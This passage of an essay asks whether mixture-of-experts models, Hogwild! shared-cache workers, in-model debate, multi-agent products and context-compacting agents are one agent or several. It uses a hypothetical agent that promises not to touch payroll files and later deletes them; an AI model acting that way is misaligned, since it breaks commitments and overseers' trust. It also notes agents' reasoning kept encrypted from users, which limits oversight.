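For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses only four of the 128 experts in each layer, or about 3.6 billion of its feed-forward parameters. If the router picked experts at random, two tokens would share no experts in 88% of the layers on average. Routers don't pick at random, though, and similar tokens probably share more experts.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the bandwidth between two experts in the same layer is zero during a step, because their outputs aren't available to other experts until the next layer. Joint training is also only partial, since a token's gradient updates only the experts that processed it. Even so, the model doesn't resemble a collective, because none of its experts could function on its own.

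Mixture of Thoughts, another system in Liu's survey, is harder to classify because its experts are complete language models. For each question, a router picks several models, and one of them attends to internal vectors from the others. The models stay frozen, and training adjusts only the router and the connecting layers. Each model could run as an agent by itself, but while they are connected, only one writes an answer, and the others work more like extra layers than like separate agents. Liu reports average gains over a rival method of 0.38% on five familiar tests and 2.92% on three unfamiliar ones, so the high-bandwidth connection didn't improve results very much.

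### Two workers with one memory

In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of one model in parallel on a single KV cache that all of them read and write. The copies exchange information continuously, rather than through a one-time handover of a cache.

With two workers, called Alice and Bob, the cache has three blocks. One holds the task and all finished paragraphs, and the other two hold the paragraphs that Alice and Bob are currently writing. Each worker reads the common block first, then the other's unfinished paragraph, then its own. An entry in an unfinished paragraph therefore has a different position for each worker, and the software corrects for this by adjusting the workers' queries, which takes much less computation than recomputing the entries. When a worker finishes a paragraph, the software moves it to the end of the common block, as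 in a group chat.

Each worker's attention heads can read the other worker's latest token while that worker is still processing it. In one respect, this connects the workers more closely than two positions in an ordinary text, where information flows only from the earlier position to the later one.

Several existing models could work like this without further training. On 817 hard math problems, two workers running QwQ-32B usually reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than one worker. They also wrote 8,192 tokens in 228 seconds, while one worker took 417 seconds. The method worked less well in long contexts, and the smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, strayed from the task.

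Rodionov and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well the workers collaborated, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (perfectly), though no pair reached 6. Workers that saw each other's tokens immediately scored higher than workers that saw only finished paragraphs, and both scored higher than workers that saw nothing. Because a language model assigned the scores, they are only rough evidence, but they suggest that how soon a message arrives matters, which a count of bits per message doesn't measure.

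The workers had access to the same memory but didn't always use it. A worker often focused so closely on its own paragraph that it overlooked a mistake the other had found or a problem the other had already solved. The researchers therefore interrupted a random worker every thousand tokens to ask whether its work was redundant, and the worker could often, but not always, tell. The workers also planned in English. In the paper's illustration, one worker, Bob, offers to compute two of three values and leaves the third to the other, Alice, who agrees in writing.

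### A debate inside one model

A single model can also write text that reads like a conversation. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared models trained to reason before answering with similar models without this training. They used another language model to look for signs of dialogue in answers to 8,262 problems. Allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, 21.3 points more likely to switch perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. These patterns were more common on harder problems.

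In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and change perspective, although the reward did not depend on dialogue. Models first trained on conversations improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on.

Kim, Lai and colleagues call this a "society of thought" and compare it to collective intelligence in human groups. The comparison seems fair as a description of the reasoning, but it's weak evidence that the model contains several agents. A single person can also object to their own reasoning or write a quarrel between characters. The voices all read the same context and contribute to the same answer. A voice would be a better candidate for an agent if it kept pursuing its own aim across many problems, even after the other voices had shown that the aim was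 mistaken.

Training can also build debates between separate agents into a model. Liu describes Latent Agents (2026), which distills a debate among several agents into one model, with a separate subspace (a set of directions in the model's vectors) for each agent. In *Mixture of Debaters* (2026), Liang, Gong and colleagues also want models to learn to debate at the level of the architecture, because existing debate systems fix the agents' roles and coordination patterns in advance.

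A model distilled from a debate may have learned only to give the answers that the debate would have reached, in which case it contains no separate debaters. Or it may still work out each debater's position in a separate subspace of its activations and then weigh the positions. Researchers could test this by switching off one subspace and checking whether only that debater's arguments disappear. Even if the positions are separate, debaters that were all trained to find the right answer would be more like one person considering several views than like several people.

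Separate agents can be surprisingly uniform. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) reports that three copies of Qwen2.5-14B with different role prompts, such as a methodical solver and a skeptical verifier, produced embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.888 on 100 grade-school math questions. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This is partly expected, because correct solutions to an easy problem look alike, but it shows that the number of contexts and the number of viewpoints can differ, in either direction.

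### Products sold as teams

The available documentation doesn't show that companies link the agents in their products through shared caches. If they did, millions of people might already be using systems like Hogwild!.

xAI's Grok 4.20 has a multi-agent version. According to xAI's *Multi Agent*, either 4 or 16 agents discuss a request and a leader agent writes the answer. Users see only the leader's tool calls and final response, while the other agents' reasoning stays encrypted. The guide doesn't cover how the agents exchange information internally or whether they share weights. Intelligibberish's *Grok 4.20 Turns AI Into a Debate Team* (2026) attributes to xAI a claim that shared weights and cache optimization keep the cost at 1.5 to 2.5 times that of a single pass. This is secondhand, and Hanks, in *Grok 4.20*, warns readers to separate what xAI has documented from what the community has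 inferred.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent* gives more detail about the company's own version, a beta feature for GPT-5.6 models. A root agent creates subagents that run on the same model and can use the same tools. Each has its own context, and they coordinate through encrypted messages. OpenAI documents shared weights but separate contexts, and no common cache. It recommends the feature for work that splits into independent parts, and advises against it when each step depends on the last or when agents would keep changing the same data.

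Even a documented shared cache might be weak evidence that two agents are communicating. If both begin with the same instructions, the software can store the keys and values for those instructions once and let both agents read them. This saves computation, but nothing one agent does reaches the other. Two strangers' conversations could share a cache in this way if they started with the same instructions. Liu warns that avoiding repeated computation isn't evidence of a more expressive form of communication.

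### An agent that continues from its own summary

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window. Many systems then replace most of the context with something shorter, which engineers call compaction. Daniel Vaughan's *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026) describes two ways OpenAI's command-line programming agent does this. It can have a model from any provider write a plain-text "handoff summary". With OpenAI's own Codex models, it receives an encrypted item that users can't read.

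In an example in OpenAI's *Compaction*, the software sends the full context once it reaches a threshold of 200,000 tokens and gets a shorter one back. The shorter context includes an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI, carries over key parts of the earlier state and reasoning and isn't meant for humans to interpret. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps the user's messages word for word but replaces the agent's messages, tool calls and their results with the encrypted item.

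A 5,000-token plain-text summary can carry at most 88,000 bits, about a fortieth of what the full 200,000 tokens could hold. The agent that continues from the summary is in the same position as a subagent that gets a relay message from a lead agent. If the summary left out a failed fix, the agent may try it again.

The channel can be wider than this. Liu describes Agent Memory, which stores an agent's KV cache on disk with four bits per number and reloads it later. This saves about 15.7 seconds of recomputation per agent for a context of 4,000 tokens. In tests on three models, a standard measure of text prediction error rose by about 3% for two and fell slightly for the third. But storing the cache doesn't free space in a full context window, so the agent still eventually has to drop or shorten something.

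### The criteria side by side

The table rates each system on the five criteria. In the rows for teams, "joint training" means that the copies were trained with one another, since the layers inside each copy were always trained together.

| System | Shared state | Bandwidth | Shared code | Joint training | Common goal |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **One model on two machines** | Yes | Wide upward, one token per step back | Yes | Yes | Yes |
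| **Mixture of experts** | Yes | Wide through the stream, none for an idle expert | Yes | Yes, for the experts each token uses | Yes |
| **Debate within one model's reasoning** | Yes | Wide | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the voices disagree |
| **Hogwild! workers** | The cache, but not the streams | Wide both ways | Yes | No | Yes, from the prompt |
| **OpenAI's subagents** | No | Text, up to the parent's whole history | Yes | Not documented | Yes, from the user's request |
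| **Grok 4.20's agents** | Not documented | Not documented | Secondhand reports only | Not documented | Yes, from the user's request |
| **One agent that summarizes its context** | Only until the next summary | Wide within a window, narrow between windows | Yes | Only if training included such summaries | Yes, if the summary preserves it |

The last column can't distinguish these systems, because their designers built each one to do a single job for a user. The first three rows are the easy cases, and they show that a model remains one agent when its parts are in different places, work only some of the time or take turns raising objections.

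The Hogwild! workers are harder to count. They share one memory and one code, and the channel between them is very wide, so a defender of the bandwidth line should probably call them one agent that writes two paragraphs at once. Little separates the workers besides the paragraphs they are writing and the short header at the start of each, which contains the worker's name. Without the headers, a worker could hardly tell which finished paragraphs were its own, much as Vera and Omar lose track of whose thoughts are whose when the engineers remove the tags.

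The workers share one memory, but the software draws each worker's next token separately. Suppose a task has two parts and each of two workers is equally likely to start on either. Both will choose the same part half the time, because neither can see the other's choice until it is made. They can sort this out a moment later, but one agent that assigned both parts in a single decision would never have the problem. I think this makes the workers two agents, at least until they settle on a plan, although someone who cares only about what the pair does over a whole task could reasonably count one.

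OpenAI's subagents share no state with their parent agent, but the parent can give a new subagent its entire history. If the subagent runs the same model, it can recompute nearly all of the parent's states from that history. At first, the two differ only in the instructions they receive next.

### Does every summary start a new agent?

Context summaries cause the most trouble for a line based on bandwidth. Suppose a task takes two million tokens of work, and the software summarizes the context in 5,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000. The first window holds 200,000 tokens of work and each later one holds 195,000, so the task takes eleven windows. Very wide channels connect everything inside a window, but only the short summary connects each window to the next. If a narrow text channel means that a lead agent and ten subagents count as eleven agents, then this single agent should also count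 as eleven, one after another.

A defender could accept this result and say that "the agent" is a convenient name for a series of short-lived agents, each of which takes over from the last. This is consistent, and it may even be a useful warning about how much gets lost. But the number of agents then depends on a setting. If the user raised the threshold to 500,000 tokens, the same job would take five agents. The view also makes it hard to hold an agent to anything. If the agent promised in the morning not to touch the payroll files and deleted them in the afternoon, the defender would have to say that one agent made the promise and another deleted the files.

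Another reply is that the windows belong together because the same weights wrote and read the summary. The writer and the reader share a code, so the reader tends to interpret the summary as it was meant. But the same is true of copies of a model on a team, including OpenAI's subagents. If shared weights are enough to unite eleven windows, they should also unite a lead and ten subagents, and then they can't distinguish one agent from a team of copies.

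Joint training could distinguish the two cases. A developer can reward a model only at the end of tasks so long that it has to summarize its context several times. Training would then favor summaries that help whoever reads them. This would fit the stages of the work to each other, but developers can train teams in the same way, as Avalon-M1's developers did. If joint training were the criterion, an agent without it would also become several agents at its first summary, even if its summaries were excellent.

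I think the defender's best reply is that bandwidth was only meant to unite parts that work at the same time. People also carry very little from one day to the next, yet someone who remembers a small part of last Tuesday's meeting is still the person who attended it. On this view, an agent is united over time because its later stage adopts the earlier one's plans and commitments as its own. This gives the right answer about the payroll files and doesn't depend on the threshold.

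It does need a second rule, though, and that rule can also count members as one agent when the defender wants to count them as several. In a sequential team, members never work at the same time. If taking up an earlier stage's plans is enough to make one agent over time, such a team can be one agent even though its members pass only short messages to each other. The defender could answer that the members have different roles, but a single agent also changes roles when it plans first and carries out the plan later.

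Copying a context makes the problem worse. Suppose OpenAI's root agent has read 180,000 tokens and creates a subagent that receives all of them. The software compacts each agent separately, so when the root soon reaches its threshold and continues from a summary, the subagent still has the full context. Judged by how much earlier context each retains, the subagent is the better candidate for being the original agent. Yet the user still talks to the root, which still collects the results and has to fulfill its commitments.

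So the defender has to explain why a few thousand tokens can unify one agent over time but not two contexts running in parallel. One possible reason is that simultaneous parts can act against each other, so they need faster communication than a note allows. This matters when the parts share a body or a bank account, but much less when three subagents are reading different documents. And even in a single agent, a later stage can undo what an earlier stage did.
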